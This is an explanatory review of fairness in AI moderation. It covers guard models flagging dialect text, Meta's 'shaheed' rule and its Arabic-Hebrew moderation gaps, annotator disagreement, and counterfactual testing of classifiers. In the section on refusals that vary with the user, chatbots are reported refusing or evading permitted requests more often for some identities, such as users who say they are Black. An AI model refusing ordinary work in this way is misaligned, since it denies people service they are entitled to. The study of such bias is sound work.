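A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a request to a chatbot or its reply is unsafe. No published test appears to compare how often guard models from 2025 or 2026 wrongly flag African American English and standard English. The closest evidence on dialect comes from filters for image requests.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 translate 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image prompts into five dialects of English. They ran the prompts through several filters, including OpenAI's moderation model and NSFW-T, an open-source classifier from 2022.

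| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T had a higher false positive rate for African American and Chicano English than for standard English, as older classifiers did, but a lower rate for Jamaican English. OpenAI's model wrongly flagged no more than about 0.3% of harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed slightly more harmful prompts in most of the dialects than in standard English.

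Kim and colleagues tested whether NSFW-T simply reacts to unfamiliar text by adding random typos to the standard prompts until their embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. The typos barely changed its false positive rate, so unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the result.

The translations are a weaker part of the study. In one prompt about a boy on a skateboard, a "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The filter may have reacted to "sick" more than to the dialect. The Chicano versions of harmless prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to the originals, only slightly above the 0.56 between two different prompts in the same category. Kim and colleagues translated the prompts back into standard English and found almost no change in meaning or toxicity, but no native speakers checked the translations.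 The largest increase in the table is therefore among the least certain.

Kim and colleagues also trained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T. When its training data contained only standard English, its false positive rates for the dialects differed from the rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the data was in dialect, the difference was about 0.1 points. This supports the explanation that such classifiers are trained on too few harmless examples of dialect, though real speech is more varied than one model's translations.

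In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested guard models on sentences that look hateful but aren't, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, and on hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. The table covers PolyGuard, a model trained in 17 languages, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard |
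|---|---|---|---|
| English: harmless sentences flagged | 41.3% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| English: hateful sentences missed | 15.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Arabic: harmless sentences flagged | 43.4% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Arabic: hateful sentences missed | 49.7% | 63.4% | 15.9% |

The small model flagged 52% of the harmless English sentences with reclaimed slurs, so guard models still make this kind of mistake. In Arabic, the two larger models could hardly tell hateful sentences from harmless ones. Given one of each, each model ranked the hateful sentence higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

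These models judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, so a hate speech test is a somewhat unfair measure of them. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that sells safety software. But the sentences come from public test suites that native speakers wrote or checked, which makes them better evidence than machine translations.

Names of groups still affect guard models too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. However, 99.3% of the Central American sentences also matched a list of sexual words, so the model may have reacted to those words more than to the region. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged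 text they reviewed, but the researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them.

Dialect also affects models that help train or monitor chatbots. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score replies during training, matched human preferences about 4% less often for African American Language than for mainstream English. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best emotion detectors wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in text with many features of the dialect. A safety system that used anger as a warning sign could make the same error.

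### Refusals that vary with the user

A chatbot can also treat the same request differently depending on who seems to be asking. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested this in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. They had ChatGPT write short introductions for invented users, five for each identity, then put each introduction before a sensitive request and sent more than 225,000 of these conversations to GPT-3.5. They kept only requests that the model refused for some users but not for all, so the rates below are much higher than in ordinary use.

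| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning requests refused | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning requests refused | 68% | 40% |

The model more often refused to argue for views that the user probably opposed. It also appeared to infer politics from other details, treating Black, female and younger users more like declared liberals. Among American football fans, it refused Los Angeles Chargers supporters 5 to 10 percentage points more often than Philadelphia Eagles supporters, depending on the type of request.

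GPT-3.5 also refused women more often than men when they asked for dangerous or illegal information, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. These results are less convincing because refusal rates for the same kind of request differed significantly between two sets of introductions for users of the same ethnicity, so five introductions may be too few to represent a group. The Asian American users also always named the country their family came from, while Black and White users often didn't.

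Tests on newer models have had mixed results. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in two open models. Qwen 3 never refused, but Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who mentioned being Black than one who mentioned being White.

Most of these refusals probably had little to do with safety. The researchers counted any failure to complete a fragment, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", as a refusal. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit policy refusals, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Users who said they were Black still got worse service, whatever the cause, because they received far more of these refusals.

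Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect weakens the model's safeguards, but the prompts in dialect left out the sentence about the user's identity and job. Out of about 2,200 prompts of each kind, Gemma evaded 630 from users who said they were Black, 116 with an instruction in African American English, and 95 with a plain standard instruction. Leaving out the personal details may therefore explain most of the drop from 630 to 116.

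Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, varied more. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), it refused political questions 1.6 times as often with a conservative biography as with a liberal one, and its refusal rates differed even more by race. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers had models answer a survey about abortion stigma as 627 invented people. Llama refused at least once for 8.1% of the White people and 75.0% of those whose race was "Other", while no other model refused. The problem therefore depends heavily on the model. None of these tests covers the leading commercial chatbots of late 2026.

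### Names of religions and the word "shaheed"

Religious words can trigger refusals even when the text contains nothing hostile. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B replied to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by saying it could not give a potentially discriminatory response. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the group that a request targeted, and every model tested refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists.

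The Arabic word *shaheed* is hard to moderate because some people use it to praise terrorists, while others use it with no such intent. English speakers usually translate it as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it respectfully for civilians killed in war and people who die in accidents. It is also a personal name. Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta's most-moderated word* describes the Board's finding that people use the word in news reports, academic discussion and human rights debates, even about people on Meta's list of dangerous individuals.

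Meta's former rule treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on that list. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* explains that the company did not remove the word on its own or when it referred to anyone else, although MediaNama (2024) described the rule as a ban on any post containing the word. According to TASM's *Panels and Abstracts* (2024), a conference programme, Meta has admitted that the word accounts for more removals under its dangerous organisations policy than any other word or phrase.

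Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board in February 2023 how to moderate the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". The Board delayed its answer after the Hamas attack on Israel that October and published it in March 2024. It recommended that Meta remove posts using the word about someone on its list of dangerous organizations and individuals only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence. The three signs were a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, and a reference to an event that Meta lists as violent. Meta had proposed six signs, but it tested the Board's version on real posts and agreed in July 2024 to adopt it in full. This table applies both rules to posts about someone on the list.

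| Post | Former rule | Rule Meta agreed to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| News report that calls the person *shaheed* | Remove | Allow |
| The same report with a photo of the person holding a rifle | Remove | Allow if it is neutral reporting |
| Tribute that calls the person *shaheed*, with the same photo | Remove | Remove |
| Short tribute with no weapon | Remove | Allow unless it glorifies the person |

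CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), from a group that monitors antisemitism online, warns that the looser rule could let through content that supports terrorism. For example, a short tribute can sincerely praise a killer without containing any of the three signs, as in the last row. The Oversight Board accepted that extremists use the word this way but considered the old restriction disproportionate.

Meta's former rule was a rule error, like the ban that covered the Himba photos, because a classifier could apply it perfectly and still remove legitimate news. Classifiers could also keep making this error after the rule changed, because Meta trains them on reviewers' decisions. Decisions made under the old rule would have trained them to treat *shaheed* beside a listed name as a violation. Meta would need to relabel those examples or outweigh them with new ones.

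### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Meta's moderation of Arabic had wider problems. During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, users complained that Meta was removing Palestinian posts. The Oversight Board called for an independent review, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy, which published its findings in September 2022.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators just before the violence began. As a result, it missed more violations in Hebrew. BSR also found that Meta wrongly removed some Israeli posts and missed some incitement in Arabic.

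One missing classifier can cause both problems. Suppose there are 100,000 posts each in Arabic and Hebrew, and 1,000 in each language break the rules. The Arabic classifier finds 700 violations and wrongly removes 990 harmless posts. Hebrew has no classifier, so moderators rely on user reports, and they find 200 violations and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. Arabic speakers lose almost ten times as many harmless posts as Hebrew speakers, while 800 violations are missed in Hebrew, compared with 300 in Arabic.

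Dialect probably made things worse. BSR judged that Meta's Arabic classifiers were likely less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because they were trained on decisions by reviewers who didn't know the dialect well. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke other dialects.

Some errors came from people and policies. A contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results, although people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Meta's policy also had no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government, which affected Palestinians because Hamas governed Gaza. BSR found several cases of unintentional bias but no intentional bias.

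BSR did not publish error rates, because it considered the data too poor for formal disclosure. It also had no data on how many posts in each language actually broke the rules. So the review can't show how large the gap was, though it is strong evidence about what caused the errors.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Since November 2024, it has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and given priority to reviewers likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no before-and-after figures. It has dropped plans to give users more specific reasons for penalties and to track hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. Without that tracking, it will be hard to tell whether the company protects these groups equally.

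The update covers only recommendations still open in mid-2024. The Hebrew classifier isn't among them, so Meta had already finished that work or closed it. In its response on *shaheed*, Meta declined to publish how accurate its classifiers for dangerous organisations are in each language, so outsiders can't check whether the gap between Arabic and Hebrew has closed.

### Religious dress in pictures

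No published test appears to have changed only a person's religious dress and measured the effect on a violence or extremism score, as the Guardian's journalist did with a bra and a "raciness" score. The closest is *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models* (2023), which found that an image-text model associated pictures of women in hijabs more strongly with the word "terrorist". When the researchers asked a question-answering model "Who is the terrorist" about a picture of two women from West Asia and North Africa, a heat map highlighted the one in a hijab.

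The question assumed that one of the women was a terrorist, and they may have differed in more than their clothes. Neither model was a safety classifier, but an extremism filter built on an image-text model's embeddings could inherit the association between hijabs and terrorism.

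## Whose judgement the labels record

Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less willing to call it offensive, so a label depends partly on who gives it and what they know. It also depends on how developers combine several annotators' answers. Most use a majority vote, so if three of five annotators call a picture harmful, developers usually store the label "harmful" and discard the other two answers.

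### From many ratings to one label

Suppose 80% of the available annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B. A certain kind of picture seems harmful to 20% of A and 90% of B, or 34% of all annotators. This table shows how likely a majority vote is to label such a picture "harmful".

| Panel | Chance of the label "harmful" |
|---|---|
| 5 people from group A | 6% |
| 5 people from group B | 99% |
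| 5 people from the whole pool | 22% |
| 25 people from the whole pool | 5% |

Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the labels more consistent but group B's view less likely to affect them. A classifier trained with cross-entropy minimises its loss on these pictures by giving them a score equal to the share labelled "harmful". It would therefore learn a score of 0.22 from panels of five and 0.05 from panels of 25. If developers trained it on every individual answer instead, it would learn 0.34.

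When annotators use a scale, developers may take the average or the most common score. On a scale from 0 to 4, a panel that answers 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4 has the same average, 1.6, as one that answers 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The most common score separates the two panels, but it gives the first a 0, which hides the objections of the two annotators who answered 4.

### DIVE's 30 groups of raters

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ratings of AI-generated images vary between groups. Its dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image it produced. The researchers recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, formed from two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. Each pair received about 32 ratings, from people in 20 to 30 of the groups. Raters scored how harmful they found the image, from 0 to 4, and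 then how harmful they thought other people would find it.

The raters disagreed a lot. Their overall reliability was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

To compare two groups, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney test. It pairs scores from the two groups and calculates

*P* = P(*B* > *W*) + ½ P(*B* = *W*)

where *B* is a Black rater's score and *W* a White rater's. The researchers compared people of the same gender and generation who were rating images on the same topic. *P* would be 0.5 if neither group tended to score higher, and it was 0.57. Rastogi and colleagues describe this as the probability that a Black rater gives the higher score, but the usual form of the measure counts a tie as half. If 40% of the comparisons were ties, the Black rater would score higher in 37% of them and the White rater in 23%.

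For harm to others, *P* was only 0.53. The average scores show why.

| | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|
| How harmful to you? | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| How harmful to others? | 1.35 | 1.15 |

White raters' average score for harm to other people was almost as high as Black raters' average for harm to themselves, so asking White raters about others instead of themselves raised scores nearly as much as switching to Black raters would have. Women scored harm to themselves higher than men did (*P* = 0.55), while generation made almost no difference.

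A group's average doesn't show whether its members agree with one another. For that, the researchers calculated a group association index (GAI):

GAI = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

An index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
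| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black raters aged 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black raters aged 44 and over | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| All White raters | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| East Asian raters aged 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Young Black raters had the most distinctive shared view of any group defined by age and ethnicity. Their agreement was still low, at 0.33, so one young Black rater's score is a poor predictor of another's. Older East Asian raters agreed less with one another than with everyone else, which may be partly because that category also included Middle Eastern people.

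These differences changed fairly few final labels. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set to get a verdict. Of 450 images chosen to represent bias, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 5 or 6%) that everyone else passed.

### Policy raters and classifiers

The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each pair. Rastogi and colleagues compared the majority view of these raters with the outputs of two image classifiers, LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2.

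| | Share of DIVE's pairs called unsafe |
|---|---|
| Policy raters | 24% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 25% |
| LlavaGuard | 34% |
| All three | 9% |

The policy raters and ShieldGemma 2 flagged about the same number of pairs, but often not the same ones. Both classifiers and the policy raters missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. An earlier report on the project, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), found that 25% of the images were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse raters. For some violent images, the disagreement was reversed.

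The way the researchers combined the scores probably inflated this gap. They took the higher of each person's two answers, then the most common of these across raters. If someone found an image harmless but thought it might offend others a good deal, their score could be 3 out of 4. Policy raters gave only one verdict, based on written rules.

The choice of images matters even more, because the researchers deliberately favoured pairs on which opinions split, especially those where most policy raters disagreed with the person who had submitted the image as unsafe. The share of pairs that most policy raters called unsafe was 53% across the whole Adversarial Nibbler collection but 24% in DIVE. DIVE was bound to make policy raters look lenient because it included so many images they had passed. The reliability of 0.24 also applies to these disputed images and would probably be higher for a typical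 batch.

Some misses are due to a classifier's policies rather than errors in applying them. ShieldGemma 2's policies cover sexual, violent and dangerous content, but not stereotypes. If it passes a picture in which every criminal is Black, it may be applying those policies correctly.

DIVE also provides little evidence about culture. All its raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least some college education. They came from one online platform, Prolific, and had agreed to view harmful content, so the ratings exclude people who avoid such pictures. Each ethnic category combines people from different cultures.

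### Comparing countries

Studies that recruit by country come closer to measuring culture, though a country contains many cultures too. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment.

The group association index ranged from 1.00 for the "Sinosphere", which includes China, to 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa. Agreement within regions was only 0.09 to 0.14, even lower than in DIVE. The selection of half the comments favoured disputed cases, so these figures probably exaggerate ordinary disagreement as well. Comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most.

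Raters could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa, even though the first three regions have far more native English speakers. Raters elsewhere may have guessed instead of admitting confusion. If so, some of the apparent differences in values come from misunderstood comments.

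Two other studies gave each item one label per country, decided by a majority vote of at least five people. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts labelled in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) used 300 English memes, translated into four other languages and labelled by people in China, Germany, India, Mexico and the United States. Both teams also pooled the answers from all countries and drew random panels of five, to see how often two panels agree when chosen without regard to nationality.

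| Agreement on whether an item is hate speech | Lee and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two random panels | 81% | 79% |
| Two countries, on average | 78.8% | 74% |
| Most similar pair | 83.7% (Australia and Britain) | 78% (Germany and the United States) |
| Least similar pair | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (India and the United States) |
| All five countries | 56.2% | 44% |

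Any two small panels disagree about a fifth of the time, even when their members are chosen at random, which partly explains why all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. On average, choosing the panels by country lowered agreement by only about two percentage points in CREHate and five in the meme study. Some pairs of countries differ much more, and American and Indian labels matched 12 points less often than those of random panels.

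One meme shows how a national difference can arise. Its caption refers to New Year in Cologne, and only the German annotators labelled it hate speech. About 1,200 people filed criminal complaints after New Year's Eve there in 2015, nearly half of them over sexual offences, and a bitter argument about refugees followed. Someone who had never heard of these events would have trouble understanding the caption's insinuation.

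Bui and colleagues also had five image-text models label the memes. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, the model's answers were closest to the American labels. Using the other countries' languages did not remove the pattern. In *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026), a language model judge gave culture-specific harms an average score of 6.92 out of 10, or 7.74 when its instructions described the relevant region.

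*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the human studies, separates safety from cultural appropriateness, which other datasets usually combine. Researchers in six Asia-Pacific countries and territories wrote questions that make sense only with a picture, such as whether to give someone the clock shown. Three local raters then judged an AI model's reply, first for safety and then for cultural appropriateness. A reply that recommends giving the clock is safe because the gift hurts nobody, but it is inappropriate in Chinese-speaking communities, where the gift is taboo because "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral".

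Agreement was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Hired annotators rated the English prompts and nine of the study's co-authors rated the Korean ones, so language may not be the cause of the gap. Parrish and colleagues still reduce the three answers to a majority label, although three people can hardly represent a country.

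### Facts and values

If two annotators disagree about whether a woman in a photo is under 18, one of them is wrong, and her date of birth would show which, but there may be no such record to check when they disagree about whether a joke is hateful.

Combining answers helps with factual questions only if people's mistakes differ. Suppose 25 annotators guess a woman's age. Each makes a random error of about five years, and all of them tend to guess two years too low because she is wearing a uniform. Averaging reduces the random error to about one year but does not reduce the two-year bias. The near-perfect agreement in the child-image dataset does not rule out such a bias.

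A majority can also outvote the one annotator who knows the answer. If four annotators mistake a Thai undergraduate's white shirt and dark skirt for a school uniform, and a fifth recognises the university's pin, the majority label is wrong. The fifth annotator's correct answer looks like noise to anyone who sees only the votes.

Many disagreements about harm involve facts, such as what a picture shows. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments from DIVE's raters. One image came from a prompt asking for red paint over a sleeping man. Most raters marked it as violent, and several commented that the paint looked like blood. Other raters took a badly drawn face as a sign of pain. People with identical views on violence could therefore score these images differently.

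Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts on which labels from the five countries differed and classified the likely reasons. Ambiguity, most often sarcasm, accounted for 44.3%, and subjectivity, such as personal bias or different attitudes to swearing, for 37.5%. More context might settle many of the ambiguous cases. The figures are rough because the two authors who classified the posts often disagreed until they discussed their answers.

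Bui and colleagues got a different result when they asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain those countries' disagreements. Sensitivity about minorities and differing social norms made up 53.6% of the reasons they gave, and language errors only 5.2%. The two teams used different categories, so comparing their results doesn't show that memes raise more questions of value than posts do.

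Some questions fall between the two kinds. Whether a clock is an offensive gift in Taiwan is a question about values, but it has a factual answer that local people know and outsiders may not. This table shows what could settle several such questions.

| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Is she under 18? | Her date of birth |
| Does she look under 18? | A survey of observers, whose background may affect the answer |
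| Is the red liquid blood? | The prompt, or a closer look |
| Would this gift offend people in Taiwan? | People who know the custom |
| Should the platform block this joke? | A decision about the rule, by someone who answers for it |

A majority vote handles all five questions the same way. But for the second, about apparent age, disagreement between observers is part of the answer. If half of them think a woman looks 16 and the rest think she looks 20, her apparent age is uncertain.

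### Disagreement as information, or one standard

Rastogi and colleagues argue that developers should preserve disagreement and build systems that can represent different groups' views. There is a good practical reason to do so. Two pictures may both be labelled "harmless" by majority vote even though 2% of people objected to one and 34% to the other. A classifier trained on the majority labels could hardly tell these pictures apart. If it were trained to predict the share of people who object, a platform could set its threshold according to the potential harm.

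It is much less clear that a classifier should imitate demographic groups. Agreement within DIVE's groups never rose far above 0.3, so a "young Black woman" setting would misrepresent many young Black women. The evidence that models can imitate groups is also weak. Rastogi and colleagues had a small version of Google's Gemma model rate the images. Its correlation with human scores averaged 0.02 with a plain prompt and 0.23 when the prompt named the group it should represent. But only the second prompt explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, which may account for the entire improvement.

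A group's judgement can also be prejudiced. In the meme study, the United States and China agreed on only 42% of the memes about transgender people, though the study probably included only about 20 such memes. A platform that followed each country's majority would protect transgender users in one country but not another. Davani and colleagues warn against basing policy on their results, writing that a group's tendency to find content offensive doesn't necessarily justify different moderation for that group.

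The main argument for one standard is consistency. If trained raters apply a written rule, a user can find out which rule a post broke and appeal, and two people who post the same picture get the same result. If the label records only the personal reactions of five raters, the user has no rule on which to base an appeal. Training can also reduce factual mistakes, for example by teaching raters that a distorted face is a flaw in the image and not a sign of pain.

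Clear instructions don't remove disagreement between raters. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports that raters in 25 of 28 pairs of world regions differed significantly in how offensive they found the same material. Giving raters a definition of offensiveness narrowed the regional differences but did not eliminate them. Adversarial Nibbler's five policy raters had much more training than that, but they still split on 22% of the prompt-image pairs. All five called 44% unsafe, and none called the other 34% unsafe.

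A single standard also reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Meta's reviewers agreed that the photo of the Himba women broke the nudity rule, but their agreement did not show that the rule was reasonable. Ratings from people in Namibia could have revealed the problem before the rule was built into a classifier.

It is better to use one rule for the decision but have many kinds of raters write and check it. A platform has to either block a picture or leave it up, and a written rule lets people challenge that choice. Ratings by different groups are most useful earlier, when the company decides what the rule should cover and whose objections deserve extra weight. For instance, it might reasonably give more weight to the people a stereotype targets than to people who merely dislike seeing those people.

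Factual questions can be answered from records or by informed annotators, without a public vote or a policy. If a rule concerns actual age, the classifier should learn from photographs of people whose birth dates are on record. When no record exists, one annotator who knows the local uniforms is more useful than several who don't. In either case, developers can easily keep the individual answers. Without them, nobody can later tell whether five annotators all chose the label "harmless" or only three of the five did.

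## Testing whether a classifier relies on a cue

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of Thai undergraduates in university uniform as under 18, compared with 5% of other adults. The uniform may be the reason, but the students are also younger than most adults and more often pictured in classrooms, so the error rates alone can't identify the cause. A heat map shows which part of a picture affects the score. The strongest test is a paired edit, which involves changing only the clothes or only the room and checking whether the decision changes.

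### One flag in 1,048 pictures

The NSFW audit by Leu and colleagues found more false positives for women and younger people, and also compared skin tones. This table covers two of its classifiers on Conceptual Captions. The 95% intervals, calculated from the counts, give the range of true rates that fit those counts reasonably well.

| | Darker skin: wrongly flagged | 95% interval | Lighter skin: wrongly flagged | 95% interval |
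|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1 of 1,048 (0.095%) | 0.002% to 0.53% | 63 of 8,607 (0.73%) | 0.56% to 0.94% |
| CLIP-classifier | 20 of 1,048 (1.9%) | 1.2% to 2.9% | 719 of 8,607 (8.4%) | 7.8% to 9.0% |

NSFW-CNN's rate for darker-skinned people comes from a single picture. The lower end of its interval is the true rate *p* at which 1,048 pictures would have only a 2.5% chance of producing one flag or more. The upper end is the rate at which they would have only a 2.5% chance of producing one flag or none:

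1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁴⁸ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.002%

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁴⁸ + 1,048 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁴⁷ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.53%

The gap is probably not due to chance. If NSFW-CNN flagged darker-skinned people at the same rate as lighter-skinned people, it would flag about eight of the 1,048 on average, and the chance of it flagging one or none would be about 0.4%. But the size of the gap is very uncertain. The measured rates differ by a factor of 7.7, and the counts are consistent with any factor from about 1.3 to 300. One more flag in the darker-skinned group would have halved the estimate. On MSCOCO, the audit's other collection, the same classifier flagged 3 of 1,358 darker-skinned people and 52 of 10,635 lighter-skinned people, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance.

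1,000 pictures are too few to measure such a rare error. Even if a classifier flagged nothing, it would take about 3,000 pictures to show with 95% confidence that its true rate was below 0.1%. Leu and colleagues advise caution for a different reason, that the lighter-skinned group was about eight times as large, but unequal group sizes don't distort the rates.

CLIP-classifier made enough mistakes to leave little doubt that its gap between skin tones is real, but skin tone may not be the cause. It flagged women far more often than men, so a group with more women would have a higher rate whatever their skin tone. Gender alone could produce the whole gap if women made up 43% of the lighter-skinned pictures and 7% of the darker-skinned ones. An imbalance that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. Readers can't check this because the published tables don't break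 the data down by gender and skin tone together.

A filter can have a lower false positive rate for darker-skinned people without working better for them. A classifier that had learned to recognise nudity mainly on light skin would wrongly flag fewer harmless pictures of darker-skinned people, but it would miss more sexual ones. The audit counted only the harmless pictures that were wrongly flagged.

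### Where a model looks

A heat map can narrow down the possible causes. If hiding a student's torso lowers an under-18 score a lot and hiding the classroom behind her changes nothing, the room is probably not responsible. But the map can't separate the effect of her uniform from that of her build or posture. Hiding part of a picture also produces an image unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the score. Heat maps are more useful for deciding what to edit than for proving that a cue matters.

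### Counting flips

A paired test starts with *N* pictures and makes a second version of each that differs only in the cue. If *y*(*I*) is 1 when the classifier flags a picture and 0 when it doesn't, then

share of pairs that flip = (1/*N*) × Σ |*y*(*I*) − *y*(*I*′)|

where *I*′ is the edited version of *I*. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, use this measure under the name "counterfactual disparity".

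Suppose a tester has 200 photos of adults in T-shirts and edits each one so that the person wears a school-style uniform instead. An under-18 classifier gives these hypothetical results.

| | Flagged in uniform | Not flagged in uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in T-shirt | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged in T-shirt | 36 | 150 |

The decision flips in 40 of the 200 pairs (20%), and 36 of those flips are towards "minor". If the edits only added noise, about half the flips would go each way. The uniform raises the false positive rate from 7% to 23%.

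The share of flips depends on the threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a test of commercial moderation services, applies the same method to text by swapping one word. It reports an average toxicity score of 0.42 for "Being Muslim is fun" and 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun". A service that produced those scores would treat the two sentences differently at a threshold of 0.4 and identically at 0.5. Testers should therefore report the average change in score as well as the flips.

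If the classifier is a model that answers questions about pictures, the wording of the question can also affect the result. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked such models five versions of the same question, such as "Is the person in the image [trait]?" and "Does the person look [trait]?". The answers differed significantly, so a test with a single wording could miss a bias or exaggerate it.

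### When the edit itself causes the flip

Image editors often change more than the tester asked for, whereas swapping a word leaves the rest of a sentence intact. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) shows editors changing the clothes or background as well when told to change a smile or a hairstyle. If an editor smooths people's skin whenever it adds a school uniform, an age classifier may react to the skin, and the tester will wrongly attribute the reaction to the uniform.

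Jung and colleagues used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in photos, then had five people check each pair of original and edited photos. Only 230 of 720 pairs from one collection and 144 of 632 from another passed. When the editor made women look masculine, it also tended to remove their make-up. The researchers accepted that change because rejecting it would have left them with too few pairs. Any change in the classifier's output in their test could therefore be partly due to make-up.

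Other image-editing tools have had mixed success. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 72% of edits failed an automatic check and 23% of the rest failed a human one, which left about one in five. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) reports that people approved 98% of the pictures they reviewed. The three teams asked for different edits and applied different standards, so their figures can't be used to rank the tools.

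A classifier can react to editing traces that people don't notice, so discarding bad edits is not enough. A control edit helps to estimate the effect of these traces. In the invented example, the tester could use the same software to replace each T-shirt with one of another colour. If the false positive rate rose from 7% to 9%, editing alone would account for about 2 points, and the uniform's effect would be 23 − 9 = 14 points instead of 16.

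*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) builds this subtraction into its measure. Mohammad and Younis erase an object from a scene that suggests it should be there, then ask a model whether the object is present. For comparison, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Any damage from the editing affects both answers, so most of it should cancel out. In two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

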